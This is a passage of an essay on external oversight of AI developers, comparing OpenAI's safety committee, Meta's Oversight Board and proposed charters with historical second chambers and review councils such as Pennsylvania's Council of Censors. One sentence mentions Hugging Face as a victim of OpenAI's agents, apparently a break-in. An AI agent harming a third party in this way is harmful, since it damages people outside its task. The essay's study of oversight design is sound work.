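OpenAI relies on a committee of its directors, the Safety and Security Committee. Sam Altman was a member when the company set it up in May 2024. He left that September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman.

The committee gained a firmer legal basis in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured and made commitments to the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The committee now belongs to the non-profit foundation that controls the company. It can require safety measures and halt the release of a model. Its chair must sit on the foundation's board and cannot sit on the company's board, though he can attend its meetings.

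On paper, this committee can stop a product before anyone uses it, a power that neither Meta's Board nor Anthropic's trust has. But its members come from boards responsible for OpenAI's success, and Just Security notes that its decisions are not public. The same article criticizes the committee for not preventing OpenAI from adding mental health features to ChatGPT, despite calls for caution from former employees and others. Without published decisions, outsiders cannot tell whether the committee had good reasons to allow the features or never considered them.

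### Should AI companies copy the Oversight Board?

Yoshino and Lemos think AI companies should create bodies that take specific decisions and publish their reasons. They set out minimum conditions:

- funding that the company cannot take back
- fixed, staggered terms, with removal only for cause
- members from around the world
- published decisions with reasons
- a defined remit that can adapt as the company changes
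- a clear line between binding decisions and advice, with a public response to both

The Just Security article proposes a more independent body than the Board has been. It argues that the company should have no role in appointing the body, and that an industry-wide fund should eventually replace money from a single company. It also recommends that the body anticipate risks instead of waiting for individual cases.

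The main argument for copying the Board is that Meta gave it binding power without any law requiring this, and its members have overruled the company for years while keeping their seats. No outside evaluator of an AI developer yet has a comparable combination of power and record. A voluntary body can also start work long before a legislature agrees on a bill.

The main objection to these bodies is that the company that sets one up also decides what it can review. An AI developer could give a distinguished board binding power over complaints about individual chatbot answers but keep the decision to release a new model for itself. The board might then overrule the company every week and still have no say over the decisions that carry the gravest risks.

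A similar problem arises when the company writes the standards its board applies, as Meta does. If a board had been judging Anthropic by its safety policy in February 2026, the company's revision of that policy would have left the board with a weaker promise to enforce. Yoshino and Lemos anticipate this and ask for standards that the company cannot change for day-to-day convenience. They suggest human rights law as one source, which works well for speech but offers little help in deciding how much risk of a cyberattack is acceptable.

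The Board's procedures would also need to change. A person must have an active Facebook or Instagram account to appeal to it. Hugging Face, a victim of OpenAI's agents in July 2026, shouldn't need a ChatGPT account to complain. The Board aims to decide ordinary cases within 90 days of announcing them and urgent ones within 30. Meta can restore a post after that long, but a developer can't undo a break-in or recall an openly released model that people have already copied.

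AI developers would be easier to review than Meta in one respect, because a developer releases only a few major models a year and a board could examine each one before release. Meta's platforms carry billions of posts, so the Board can examine only a tiny sample. The objection about remit is therefore a reason to give an AI board a different remit, with binding power over releases, a right to the test results, and a rule that the company cannot narrow either without the board's consent. Meta accepted a rule of that last kind. A developer probably would not accept all three voluntarily, because the decision to release a model is worth far more to it than any single post is to Meta.

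### Outside directors required by law

On 1 October 2026, Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, released a framework for a National AI Charter Act that would require AI companies to hold federal charters rather than leave the choice to them (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, 2026). Companies worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, and smaller ones would need one from a new federal authority. Companies would have to seek reapproval every ten years.

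Jayapal's framework would require each company's board to include a technical safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate. An independent chief safety officer would report to the board. By late November, she had not yet introduced the framework as a bill.

Directors can usually see far more than an outside evaluator because they receive the board's papers and can question executives, and they also have a vote. A director who suspects that management has hidden a problem can ask about it at the next meeting without having to negotiate for access, as an evaluator must. But directors owe duties to the company and normally keep its secrets, so a public-interest director who lost a vote on a dangerous release might not be free to tell the public. A right to report safety concerns to a regulator would partly solve this problem.

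Three seats would rarely be enough to win a vote. If Anthropic added three directors to a board of seven, the existing directors could outvote them seven to three. The new directors would have more influence when the existing directors disagreed. If the seven split four to three in favour of a release, three more votes against it would defeat it six to four.

These three directors' independence would depend on who picks them. If stockholders filled the seats in an ordinary election, Anthropic's founders could use their 50.1 per cent of the vote to choose all three, including the public's advocate. The union could elect its own representative, but no comparable group exists to choose the other two. A law could let a regulator or a panel of public-interest organisations appoint those two, and it would also have to stop stockholders from removing them, since stockholders can normally vote directors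 out.

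## Second chambers and how their members are chosen

Three public-interest directors on a board of ten will usually lose a divided vote. Members of a second chamber, the house of a legislature that revises, delays or blocks what the first house passes, avoid this problem because they vote separately. If a bill needs the consent of both houses, even a large majority in the first cannot pass it alone. It is hard to choose members who will use that power well and who do not owe their seats to the house they are meant to check.

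### Madison's argument for two unlike houses

James Madison made the classic case for a second chamber in three essays of 1788, written to win support for the proposed US Constitution. (Alexander Hamilton also claimed them, but scholars generally credit Madison.)

Madison argues in *The Federalist 51* (1788) that each branch of government should have "a will of its own", so its members should have as little say as possible in choosing the members of the others. They should also depend on the other branches as little as possible for their pay. He makes an exception for judges because they need special qualifications, which the method of choosing them should secure above all. He adds that judges hold office permanently, so they will soon stop feeling dependent on whoever appointed them.

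The legislature is the strongest branch of a republic, so Madison would divide it into two houses with "different modes of election, and different principles of action". He develops the argument in *The Federalist 62* (1788) and *The Federalist 63* (1788):

1. Representatives may betray the people who elected them. If every law needs two houses, a corrupt faction has to win over both.
2. This helps only if the houses differ. Madison thought a conspiracy between them became less likely "in proportion to the dissimilarity in the genius of the two bodies", where "genius" means character.
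3. Large assemblies give in to sudden passions. The second house should therefore be smaller, and its members should serve long enough to resist.
4. Long service also lets members learn how laws work, and lets voters hold them responsible for policies that take years to succeed or fail.
5. A long-serving house might become dangerous itself. Replacing its members at intervals brings in new people before a corrupt group can settle in.

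Madison gave no figures for the second step, but a simple calculation shows why it matters. Suppose a corrupt faction has a one-in-ten chance of controlling each house, and each house approves nine out of ten sound bills. The table compares three invented second chambers.

| How the second house decides | Chance that a corrupt scheme passes both | Chance that a sound bill passes both |
|---|---|---|
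| Always copies the first house | 10% | 90% |
| Copies it half the time, otherwise decides independently | 5.5% | 85.5% |
| Always decides independently | 1% | 81% |

An independent second house makes corrupt laws ten times rarer, but it also blocks a tenth of the sound bills that the first house approves. Madison accepted that the Senate might sometimes do harm this way. He thought the Senate was worth the risk because American legislatures passed too many laws.

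The same reasoning applies to reviewers of AI developers. Two assessors who trained at the same laboratories, use the same tests and depend on the same donors may make the same mistakes, so hiring both may add little protection over hiring one.

Madison also distrusted bodies that appoint themselves. He warned that a power independent of society might side with an unjust majority or turn against everyone. He still praised Maryland's senate, which filled its own vacancies and did not stagger its terms. But its senators faced an indirect election every five years, so anyone the senate had appointed could not keep a seat for long without outside approval. Meta's Oversight Board also chooses its own members, but no electorate can replace them all.

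Later designs followed Madison's advice to different degrees, as these four chambers show.

| Chamber | Who chooses members | Term | Who can remove them | Power over ordinary bills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States Senate | State legislatures until 1913, voters since | Six years; a third of seats every two years | Two-thirds of the Senate | Can block any bill |
| British House of Lords | Mainly the prime minister and other party leaders | Life | The House itself, for serious misconduct | Can delay most bills by about a year |
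| Canadian Senate | The prime minister, with advice from an appointments board | Until age 75 | The Senate, on narrow constitutional grounds | Can legally block any bill, but rarely does |
| German Bundesrat | State governments | Not fixed | The state government, at any time | Can block bills that particularly affect the states |

### Why American voters took over the choice of senators

Madison expected state legislatures to choose senators more carefully than voters would, and to link the states to the new federal government. Some legislatures instructed their senators how to vote, and John Tyler of Virginia resigned in 1836 rather than follow his instructions. But legislatures could not recall a senator, so one who ignored his instructions kept his seat until his term ended.

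State legislatures turned out to be poor at electing US senators. When their members could not agree on a candidate, the seat stayed empty. The Senate's historians count 45 deadlocks in 20 states between 1891 and 1905, and Delaware had no senators from 1901 to 1903. A rich candidate could also try to buy the few dozen votes he needed. William Clark, a Montana copper magnate, resigned in 1900 after a Senate committee found that his supporters had bribed legislators. In 1912, the Senate annulled the election of William Lorimer of Illinois because of bribery.

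The system also distorted state politics, because people sometimes voted for a state legislator only to influence the choice of senator. Oregon got round the constitutional rule by letting voters choose between the Senate candidates and letting candidates for the legislature promise in advance to elect the winner. By 1912, more than half the states gave voters some say in choosing senators.

Senators had resisted reform for years, but more and more of them owed their seats to a popular vote. Many states were also demanding a constitutional convention, which might have changed much more than the Senate. Congress sent the Seventeenth Amendment to the states in 1912, and they ratified it in 1913.

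The amendment dealt with both problems. Millions of voters are harder to bribe than a few dozen legislators, and an election produces a winner even when opinion is divided. States may also let their governors fill a vacancy until the next election. Thomas's double approval for a self-regulatory AI board includes no similar way to fill a vacancy temporarily.

But popular election made the two houses more alike. Senators still represent whole states, serve three times as long as members of the House of Representatives, and are elected in staggered groups. Yet they now seek votes from the same public and through the same parties as House members, so a national swing can give one party both houses. In November 2026 the Democrats won both, although only about a third of the Senate's seats were on the ballot.

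### The House of Lords and its Appointments Commission

For most of its 700 years, the House of Lords consisted of bishops and a larger number of noblemen who inherited their seats. In the 1950s, governments began adding life peers, whose seats do not pass to their children. Tony Blair's government removed most of the 750 hereditary peers in 1999 but let 92 remain, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lords a-leaving* (2026). On 29 April 2026, the UK Parliament's *House of Lords (Hereditary Peers) Act 2026* ended the remaining hereditary right to sit.

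In June, UK Parliament's *Lords membership* page showed 775 eligible members: 246 Conservatives, 216 from the governing Labour Party, 156 crossbenchers (who belong to no party), 74 Liberal Democrats, 22 bishops and 61 others. No party can win a vote alone if everyone attends. Party leaders still nominate new members, as the Prime Minister's Office's *Political Peerages July 2026* shows.

The House of Lords Appointments Commission has much less influence over membership than its name suggests. It recommends some non-party members and checks the parties' nominees for propriety. *Peer pressure* (2025), by the Committee on Standards in Public Life, explains that this check covers whether a nominee is in good standing and whether their past conduct might bring the House into disrepute. The parties judge their nominees' suitability and merit themselves. The Commission's chair repeated this division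 of work to party leaders in *Information provided for vetting* (2026).

According to the House of Lords Appointments Commission's *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025), 80 people whom the Commission vetted or recommended joined the Lords that year. Of these, 76 joined the party benches, two were crossbenchers whom the prime minister chose for their public service, and only two were people whom the Commission chose. The previous report, *Annual Report 2023* (2024), says that nobody asked the Commission to recommend non-party members during that period.

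Vetting stops some appointments. In 2023, the Commission examined nominees put forward by two former prime ministers, Boris Johnson and Liz Truss. Ten joined the Lords, and the Commission could not support another nine. But the prime minister does not have to follow its advice. In December 2020, Johnson gave a seat to Peter Cruddas, a Conservative donor, after the Commission advised against it.

A member of the Lords described the prime minister's power of appointment as "more or less unchecked", in a debate reproduced in Westminster Brief's *House of Lords (Hereditary Peers) Bill*. Shortly before, the government had suggested that parties provide a short note on each nominee's qualifications. Such a note might embarrass a leader who nominated an unqualified friend, but the Commission still couldn't reject that person for lack of merit. Anyone designing an AI review body should decide early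 whether its appointments commission can reject unqualified nominees, because a commission that checks only for conflicts of interest could approve an honest panel that knows nothing about AI.

### Secure seats in a chamber without a size limit

A prime minister cannot dismiss a member of the Lords over a vote. The House can expel members for serious misconduct, and members can also retire. Peter Mandelson, a former Labour minister, left in February 2026 after revelations about his friendship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Thompson reports in *Mandelson peerage to be removed ‘as soon as the opportunity arises’* that he keeps his title unless Parliament passes an Act to remove it.

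A prime minister cannot remove opponents from the House of Lords but can outnumber them by appointing new members, because no law limits the size of the House. In the debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Report (2nd Day) (Continued)* (2025), a speaker explained that new governments usually begin with fewer members than the opposition and use appointments to catch up. Labour then had 75 fewer members than the Conservatives. By June 2026 the gap had shrunk to 30, partly because the Conservatives had lost more hereditary peers than Labour. A review board could avoid this problem by having a fixed number of seats, since protection from removal would be much less effective if new members could always be added.

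The end of hereditary membership gave party leaders more control. On 10 March 2026, 85 hereditary peers still sat in the House, all of them men, according to the House of Lords Library. Inheriting a seat is hard to defend, but these peers did not need a party leader's favour to get one. Since December 2025, the government has given life peerages to 29 of them (15 Conservatives, ten crossbenchers, two Labour members and two Liberal Democrats), who therefore kept their places by appointment.

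Life terms also make the House old and slow to change. In July 2026, a Lords committee proposed a retirement age of 85 from July 2029, falling one year at a time to 80. UK Parliament's *Peers* (2026), a written answer, shows that 147 current members, not counting bishops, would leave in the first year. A flat retirement age of 80 would remove 250 at once.

Unless the reform also limits new appointments, the prime minister of the day could replace most of them with allies. Lord Burns, a former senior civil servant, proposed a more complete set of rules in 2017, including a limit on the number of members, 15-year terms for new ones, and a party balance that follows election results. Llewelyn reports in *Labour must honour its manifesto and replace House of Lords* that Burns told the Lords in October 2026 that successive prime ministers had shown little interest. Their reluctance is understandable,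 since each rule would reduce their power.

Members of a second chamber who are independent of the House of Commons may still have ties to business. *Lords on Boards* (Macartney, 2026) reports that more than 260 peers each have several shareholdings worth over £100,000 apiece, and that most of these peers joined after 2010. A life peer with such investments may be willing to defy the prime minister but still treat a company leniently because he owns shares in it.

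### What the Lords can delay

The Lords "can amend but not block" legislation, according to Reuters, quoted in The Week's *Britain ousts hereditary peers from House of Lords*. Under the Parliament Acts of 1911 and 1949, the Commons can pass most bills without the Lords' consent after a delay of about a year. For bills that deal only with taxes or public spending, the delay is one month.

The Commons can overrule the Lords on almost any policy, but the Lords can still block a bill that would extend a Parliament beyond five years. The Commons therefore needs the Lords' consent to postpone its own election past that limit. An AI law could similarly let a developer or minister override a reviewer on ordinary matters but require the reviewer's consent to any change in its budget or mandate.

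### The Canadian Senate since 2016

Canada's 105 senators serve until the age of 75. The governor general appoints them on the prime minister's advice, and for most of the country's history prime ministers used the seats to reward party supporters. In 2014 Justin Trudeau, then an opposition leader, removed all senators from the Liberal Party's parliamentary group. In 2016, as prime minister, he created an advisory board to recommend independent candidates.

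The federal cabinet appoints the board's members. Three are permanent federal members, joined by two from each province or territory with a vacancy. Qualified Canadians can apply directly for a Senate seat. The board normally gives the prime minister five unranked names for each seat, and the prime minister can ignore the list.

A list of five gives the prime minister plenty of room for political choice. Suppose 40 per cent of qualified candidates sympathise with the government, and the board ignores this when it draws up the list. The chance that a list of five contains at least one sympathiser is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92 per cent. The chance would be 64 per cent with a list of two and 40 per cent with only one name. Shortening the list would limit the prime minister's influence more than adding another round of interviews.

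Éric Grenier of CBC News calculated in 2017 that the senators Trudeau had appointed voted with the government about 95 per cent of the time. Critics could reasonably question their independence on this basis, but the figure is difficult to interpret because many Senate votes concern bills that few people oppose. If 90 votes out of 100 were of this kind, a senator who opposed the government on half of the other ten would still have voted with it 95 per cent of the time.

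Close votes on important bills are better evidence. In June 2019, the Senate approved a ban on oil tankers off the northern coast of British Columbia by 49 votes to 46, so the government could not count on its own appointees to pass the bill comfortably. The Senate also amended government bills much more often after the reform, but it usually gave way when the Commons insisted. It did so in 2018, after the government rejected 13 of the Senate's changes to a bill that legalised cannabis.

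The reform seems to have loosened party discipline more than it changed the senators' political outlook. No party group enforces the government's line, and senators have secure seats until 75, so they have little to fear from voting against a bill. But a prime minister who picks people with similar views does not need party discipline to get their votes. A clearer test would be how Trudeau's appointees treat a government of another party, but the Liberals won every general election from 2015 to 2025.

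### Delegates with instructions in the German Bundesrat

The members of Germany's Bundesrat serve in the governments of the country's 16 states. Each state government appoints its delegates, tells them how to vote and can recall them at any time. A state has between three and six votes, depending on its population, and must cast them all the same way. There are 69 votes in total.

In March 2002, Brandenburg's governing parties disagreed about an immigration bill in the Bundesrat, where each state must cast its votes as a block. One of the state's ministers voted yes and another voted no. The president of the Bundesrat asked the state's premier, who said yes, and counted all four of Brandenburg's votes in favour. The Federal Constitutional Court annulled the law that December because Brandenburg had not voted as a block.

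German state governments whose coalition parties cannot agree on a bill usually abstain in the Bundesrat. A bill that needs the Bundesrat's consent must win 35 of the 69 votes, so an abstention has the same effect as a no. A state government can therefore help to block a bill that one of its parties supports.

The Bundesrat is well separated from the first house by Madison's standards, because the Bundestag has no say in choosing the Bundesrat's members. Those members also have useful knowledge, since the states carry out most federal laws and their officials often know whether a rule will work. But the members have no security of tenure, and their judgement counts for little once their state government has decided. National parties also run the states. The federal opposition can use the Bundesrat to block the government's bills if it governs enough states, and the check may be weak if the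 federal governing parties control most of them.

The Bundesrat can block laws that particularly affect the states, such as some tax laws and constitutional amendments. On other bills it can only object, and the Bundestag can override the objection, normally with a majority of all its members. When the houses disagree, a committee with 16 members from each tries to find a compromise. The committee's members are not bound by instructions, so that they can bargain.

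An AI review board could have the same problem if its members took instructions from the developers or agencies that sent them. New evidence presented at a meeting could not change a member's vote until that member's employer agreed.

### The objection attributed to Sieyès

The best-known objection to second chambers is that they are useless when they agree with the first chamber and harmful when they disagree. It is usually credited to Emmanuel-Joseph Sieyès, a political theorist of the French Revolution, though its exact origin is uncertain. If the people have one will and the first chamber already expresses it, as the objection assumes, a second chamber can only repeat the people's decision or obstruct it.

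The assumption is too strong, because a house can make mistakes that its own voters would regret. Suppose the first house passes 100 bills, 20 of which contain a serious error. A second house examines them independently and spots 15 of the 20 faulty bills, but also wrongly objects to 10 of the 80 sound ones.

- The second house approves 75 bills, of which five, or about 7 per cent, are faulty.
- It objects to 25 bills, of which 15, or 60 per cent, are faulty.

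The second chamber's agreement is useful because it cuts the chance that a bill has a serious error from 20 per cent to 7 per cent. Its disagreement is also useful, since 15 of the 25 bills it rejects need more work. The other ten do not, which is a good reason to let the first house reconsider and sometimes insist on a bill. The objection is much stronger against a second chamber that merely copies the first, because its approval adds no information.

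George Tsebelis and Jeannette Money give a fuller answer in *Bicameralism* (1997), a study of two-house legislatures. They point out that the houses rarely just accept or reject a bill, and that in many countries it goes back and forth between them, with each able to propose changes. When both houses want the same result, the extra readings add information and improve the bill. Otherwise they bargain, and the outcome depends on how long the exchange can last, who has the final say and which house is more impatient.

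A chamber that can only delay a bill can still change it, because the government may prefer accepting amendments to waiting. Suppose a bill is worth 100 points to the government if it passes today and 80 if it passes in a year. The government should accept any amendments that reduce the bill's value by less than 20 points. If the government has an even chance of losing an election during that year, and would lose the bill too, waiting is worth only half of 80, or 40. It should then accept amendments that reduce the bill's value by up to 60 points, three times as much as before, even though the chamber's power of delay is the same.

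The bill on hereditary peers involved the same kind of bargaining. The government introduced it in September 2024, and the Lords dropped their objections only in March 2026, after ministers had promised life peerages to the opposition and the crossbenchers. The government said it accepted that both groups relied on the experience of some hereditary members. That reason was plausible, but the peers had also saved seats for some of their colleagues by using their power to delay the bill. Tsebelis and Money show that delay gives a second chamber influence, but their argument doesn't establish that the chamber will use it for the public's benefit.

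A reviewer that could delay a model's release for 30 days would have similar influence over a developer. If a competing product was about to come out, the developer might fix a problem within a week rather than lose a month. The reviewer would need to publish its reasons for the delay, so that outsiders could see what it had sought from the developer.

### Legitimacy, expertise and distance from the first house

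A chamber's legal powers are a poor guide to what it will do. Canada's senators can reject almost any bill, but they usually yield to the Commons because, unlike its members, they are not elected. American senators, who are elected, block bills freely. Madison noticed the same pattern in Britain, where the rich and hereditary House of Lords could not defend itself against the elected house. He concluded that the branch with the people on its side would generally win.

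Election would therefore make the Lords bolder. Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in 2026, wants a smaller chamber and eventually a "Senate of Regions and Nations", according to *Andy Burnham says he won't hold back on early changes* (Mahmood, 2026). In the October debate, the Liberal Democrat Lord Scriven argued for a fully elected house on the principle that the right to make law comes from the people.

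Electing members also has drawbacks. Horne, who worked as a lawyer for committees of both houses, thinks the Lords examine bills better than the Commons do (*The Challenge of Lords Reform*, 2026). Members of the Commons are busy with their constituents and under pressure from their parties, whereas some peers bring technical expertise and most work together fairly well. Few retired scientists or judges would want to campaign for election, so an elected chamber would probably consist mostly of party politicians. If they were elected on the same day as the Commons, the two houses might agree too often to check each other effectively.

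Appointment can bring scientists and judges into a second chamber. In Britain and Canada, however, the prime minister chooses the members, so their independence from the government depends on the prime minister's restraint. Giving an independent commission the final decision would make members more independent, but they would have an even weaker claim to overrule elected politicians. Germany's Bundesrat avoids this problem because its members are delegates of elected state governments. They have a mandate and practical knowledge, but they are not free to change their minds.

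An expert panel on AI would have much the same strengths and weaknesses as an appointed chamber. The law could let the panel delay a model on its own authority but require elected officials to confirm any permanent ban within a fixed time.

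## Councils created to review the other branches of government

A second chamber reviews bills, but it also helps make the laws, so it is partly responsible for bad ones. Some constitutions have created a separate body to check whether the other branches stay within their powers. The four councils in this section differ most in when they carried out their reviews and what they could enforce.

| Body | Who chose the reviewers | When they reviewed | What they could enforce |
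|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania's Council of Censors, 1776 to 1790 | Voters in each county and city | One year in seven | Could demand evidence and order impeachments, but only recommend repeal of a law |
| Vermont's Council of Censors, 1777 to 1870 | Voters of the whole state | One year in seven | As in Pennsylvania |
| New York's Council of Revision, 1777 to 1821 | Nobody; members sat because of their other offices | Every bill, before it became law | A veto that two-thirds of both houses could override |
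| South Africa's Public Protector | The president, on parliament's recommendation | At any time | Remedies that bind unless a court sets them aside |

### Pennsylvania's Council of Censors

Pennsylvania's constitution of 1776 gave most power to a single elected Assembly, with no upper house and no governor to veto its bills. The Council of Censors was meant to keep the Assembly and the executive within their powers. (The original censors were officials of ancient Rome who could expel a senator.)

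Pennsylvania's 1776 constitution called for voters in each county and in the city of Philadelphia to elect two censors every seven years from October 1783. Section 47, reproduced on the Pennsylvania Historical and Museum Commission's page *Pennsylvania Constitution of 1776*, required the censors to find out whether the government had kept the constitution, taxed people justly and carried out the laws. They could summon witnesses and papers, censure officials in public and order impeachments. If they thought a law unconstitutional, they could only recommend that the Assembly repeal it. Their powers ended a year after their election.

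The censors could also call a convention to amend the constitution if two-thirds of all elected members agreed. The Assembly had no power to change the constitution. The censors therefore had to judge both whether the government had obeyed the constitution and whether the state should keep it.

The council soon focused on whether to keep the constitution. *The Council of Censors* (Meader, 1899) reports that it met in November 1783 and voted in January for a second legislative house, a single governor with a veto, judges with secure tenure and the abolition of the council itself. Each proposal passed by 12 votes to 9. Calling a convention required two-thirds of the full council, or 18 votes if the council had 26 members, as Meader's figures imply. Every county had two censors regardless of population, and one critic complained that members representing an eighth of the state could block the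 other seven-eighths.

The majority adjourned until June 1784, and both sides appealed to the public. By August, when the council took up its remaining business, the majority had lost three members and the defenders of the constitution had gained four. In September the council voted 14 to 8 that no convention was necessary. It also did the job that it alone had been created to do, publishing a detailed list of ways the government had broken the constitution.

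### Madison's criticism

Madison used the council as evidence in *The Federalist 50* (1788), where he argued against reviewing a government at fixed intervals. If the intervals are short, the reviewers judge recent measures while people are still angry about them. The prospect of censure in ten or twenty years, however, will not stop a legislature that badly wants something now, and the damage may be complete or hard to undo by the time the reviewers meet.

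Pennsylvania elected a council only every seven years, so its review could come too late. An official who broke the constitution just after one council's powers expired would not face another for six years. Members of the Assembly could serve only four years in seven, so an offender might have left office long before the review. A 1784 pamphlet pointed out that by then the guilty might be dead or have run away.

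Madison's other criticism was that several of the most active censors had, during the previous seven years, held the offices under review and supported or opposed the measures they now had to judge. The modern editors of his essay count among the censors two former vice-presidents of the state, six other former members of its executive council, two former speakers and 14 former assemblymen, with some people belonging to more than one group. George Bryan, one of the vice-presidents, was also widely thought to have helped design the constitution. He joined the council halfway through, after a by-election.

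The censors split into two fixed parties. Madison noticed that the same names stood on opposite sides of every question, even trivial or unrelated ones, and concluded that "passion, not reason, must have presided". Such a pattern is unlikely to arise by chance if members decide independently. Two members with an even chance of agreeing on each question would agree on ten in a row only about once in a thousand times. Members might also vote together because they share principles, so the pattern doesn't prove bad faith. But outsiders could apply the same test to any AI review board that published its members' votes.

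Madison did not think excluding former officials would solve the problem, because the work would pass to less capable people who belonged to the same parties and owed those parties their election. Rules that bar former laboratory staff from reviewing AI developers could have a similar result if the remaining candidates have the same loyalties and know less.

He was defending a federal constitution that had no such council, and he admitted that a single experiment might not settle the matter. The design also gave the parties an unusually strong reason to fight, because each seat carried a vote on whether the whole constitution survived. A council that could only report breaches would still have attracted partisans, but they would have had less at stake. Joseph Reed, a former head of the state's executive, thought the reformers would have done better by proposing fewer changes.

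The council also achieved little. Madison had never heard of its rulings changing how the government behaved, and he believed that the Assembly had rejected one of its interpretations and prevailed.

In September 1789, the Assembly voted 39 to 17 to call a convention of its own. Ten members protested that it had no right to. Supporters replied that the people could change their government whenever they liked, and that the censors' method was too slow and gave small counties too much weight. The new constitution of 1790 dropped the council weeks before voters were due to elect the second one. The Assembly had thus started the process that abolished the council meant to review it, and no censors were in office to object.

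### Vermont's thirteen councils

Vermont copied Pennsylvania's council in 1777 and kept it for more than 90 years. According to *The Amendment Process*, a history by the state archives (VSARA), Vermont elected 13 censors from the whole state instead of two from each county, and added a rule that nobody could be a censor while serving in the legislature or the executive.

The ban prevented censors from reviewing a body they still belonged to, but it did not exclude people who had recently left. Because the vote was statewide, the largest party could win all 13 seats. This made Vermont's councils less likely than Pennsylvania's to deadlock, but it could leave the minority with no seats.

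The censors' power to order impeachments had little force because the legislature, which received the orders, also decided the outcome. In 1799 they ordered it to impeach William Coley, the sheriff of Bennington County, for charging too much to summon jurors. A legislative committee found that he could have charged about a dollar more than the disputed $38.27, and the legislature dismissed the order. Three days later, another committee interpreted the law on fees in a way that would have ruled out some of his charges. The censors published the contradiction in their address to the people, but they could not make the legislature reopen the case.

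The censors had no more success in amending the constitution. Their amendments went to conventions in which each town normally had one delegate, whatever its size. The council first proposed a state senate in 1792. Conventions rejected the idea four times before accepting it in 1836, by 116 votes to 113. The council of 1855 tried to avoid equal representation of towns by calling a convention with delegates apportioned by population. The delegates met in 1857, declared that the council had acted unwisely, and adjourned without considering its amendments.

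In 1869, the censor Joseph Colburn argued for abolishing the council. He recalled that an earlier council had censured laws passed during the War of 1812, but too late: "It undid nothing, it righted nothing." Voters had already removed the legislators responsible. In his view, elections and the state's supreme court gave people enough protection, and neither required a seven-year wait. His opponents replied that legislators would tinker with the constitution if they could propose amendments themselves.

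According to the archives, there was also a less principled reason to abolish Vermont's council. The Republican Party's strength lay in its town organisations, and the council kept trying to reduce the towns' power. The convention of 1870 voted 123 to 85 to abolish the council. It may have lasted so long partly because it could rarely force anyone to act, and it was in danger once a powerful party saw it as a threat.

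### New York's Council of Revision

From 1777, New York sent every bill that passed both houses to a council made up of the governor, the chancellor (the state's senior judge in equity cases) and the judges of the state supreme court. The governor and any two of the other members could act for the council. It had ten days to return a bill with its objections. If it did, the bill needed a two-thirds vote in each house to become law.

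This council had no specially appointed members. The judges held their posts during good behaviour until the age of 60, so legislators could not remove them for an unwelcome veto. They also had no part in drafting the bills, so they were not reviewing their own work.

The members of New York's Council of Revision did not limit themselves to constitutional questions. Street's *The Council of Revision of the State of New York* records a veto of March 1785 against a bill to incorporate the tradesmen and mechanics of New York City. One objection was that the bill's charitable purpose did not require incorporation, because many charitable societies managed without it. A legislator could have made the same point in debate. Lawyers have no special skill in deciding whether tradesmen need a charitable corporation, and the council was overruling people whom voters had chosen to make such decisions.

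By the usual count, the council vetoed 169 of about 6,590 bills, and the legislature overrode 51 of those vetoes. An older count gives 128 vetoes and 17 overrides. On either count, between 110 and 120 vetoes stood, fewer than three a year. The council may also have improved bills it never vetoed, because legislators knew that judges would read them.

Illinois adopted New York's system in 1818 but let a simple majority of both houses override a veto, so the same majority that had passed a bill could pass it again. Its council vetoed 104 of 3,158 bills over 30 years, according to Illinois Courts. That rate, a little over 3 per cent, was close to New York's.

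The New York council's main advantage over the censors was that it could stop a bad law before anyone had suffered from it or come to depend on it. An AI reviewer that examines models before release has the same advantage over one that reports every few years. But continuous review also meant that the New York judges had to take sides in every political dispute that produced a bill, and they reviewed about 150 bills a year.

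This eventually led to the council's abolition. The council vetoed popular measures during the War of 1812. In November 1820, it vetoed a bill to call a constitutional convention, with Governor DeWitt Clinton breaking the tie. The council objected that voters should first decide whether they wanted a convention. This was reasonable, but its members also had a personal interest in delay because they knew a convention might abolish the council. The legislature put the question to the voters in 1821, and they approved a convention by about three to one.

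The convention abolished the council and gave the veto to the governor alone. *Council of Revision, New York*, an encyclopedia entry, explains that the governor's veto was thought sufficient. Critics had also complained that the council drew judges into party politics. Voters could remove a governor whose vetoes they disliked but could not remove a judge.

### Why the Philadelphia convention said no

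New York's council was apparently the model for a national one that Madison supported at the Philadelphia convention of 1787. The president and some federal judges would have reviewed every act of Congress. Delegates voted the idea down on 6 June, 21 July and 15 August. In July, three states voted in favour, four voted against and two were divided.

Madison and his ally James Wilson argued that courts could refuse to apply an unconstitutional law, but would have to apply one that was merely unjust or foolish. They concluded that judges needed a chance to object before a bill became law. Madison also feared that the president would be too weak to resist Congress without help.

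Their opponents made several replies, according to Madison's own notes:

- Judges would already be able to check Congress when they decided whether a law was constitutional (Elbridge Gerry).
- They should come to a law without the bias of having helped to make it (Rufus King).
- They had no special knowledge of public policy (Nathaniel Gorham).
- If they joined in the veto as well as deciding cases, they would get to reject the same law twice (Luther Martin).

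King notes that a judge who has let a bill through may find it embarrassing to strike down the law later. The FRONTIER Act would put licensed verifiers in a similar position, because they would judge how developers responded to their recommendations. If the recommended changes failed, the verifier would have to criticise its own advice in the next report. Having a different verifier review the changes would avoid this.

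The convention gave the veto to the president alone and left judges to consider laws after they were enacted. This kept judges from reviewing laws they had helped shape, but it meant nobody outside politics would examine a federal bill before it took effect.

### Guarantor institutions

Modern constitutions have returned to the idea of a separate reviewer, but they usually make it permanent. The legal scholar Mark Tushnet explains why in *The New Fourth Branch* (2021). Madison expected each branch to defend its powers against the others. Political parties weaken this check, because legislators often protect a president of their own party. Politicians of every party also have a conflict of interest in some subjects, such as election rules and corruption investigations. Tushnet argues that these subjects need institutions outside the usual three branches.

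Khaitan (2021), in *Guarantor Institutions*, argues that some of the bodies often grouped together as a "fourth branch", such as electoral commissions, auditors general and anti-corruption agencies, are better understood as guarantors. Each guarantor is created to protect a particular constitutional rule that powerful people could otherwise frustrate. Both the rule and the institution that guards it must be entrenched, meaning protected to some extent from ordinary political change. For Khaitan, this double protection distinguishes guarantors from ordinary regulators.

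A permanent reviewer of AI developers could guarantee little if the companies could rewrite the rules, as Anthropic did with its safety policy in February 2026. But making detailed rules hard to change would be a mistake while nobody knows which safety tests will still make sense in three years. A law could entrench the reviewer's existence, budget and right to see evidence, and leave the tests easy to revise.

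### South Africa's Public Protector

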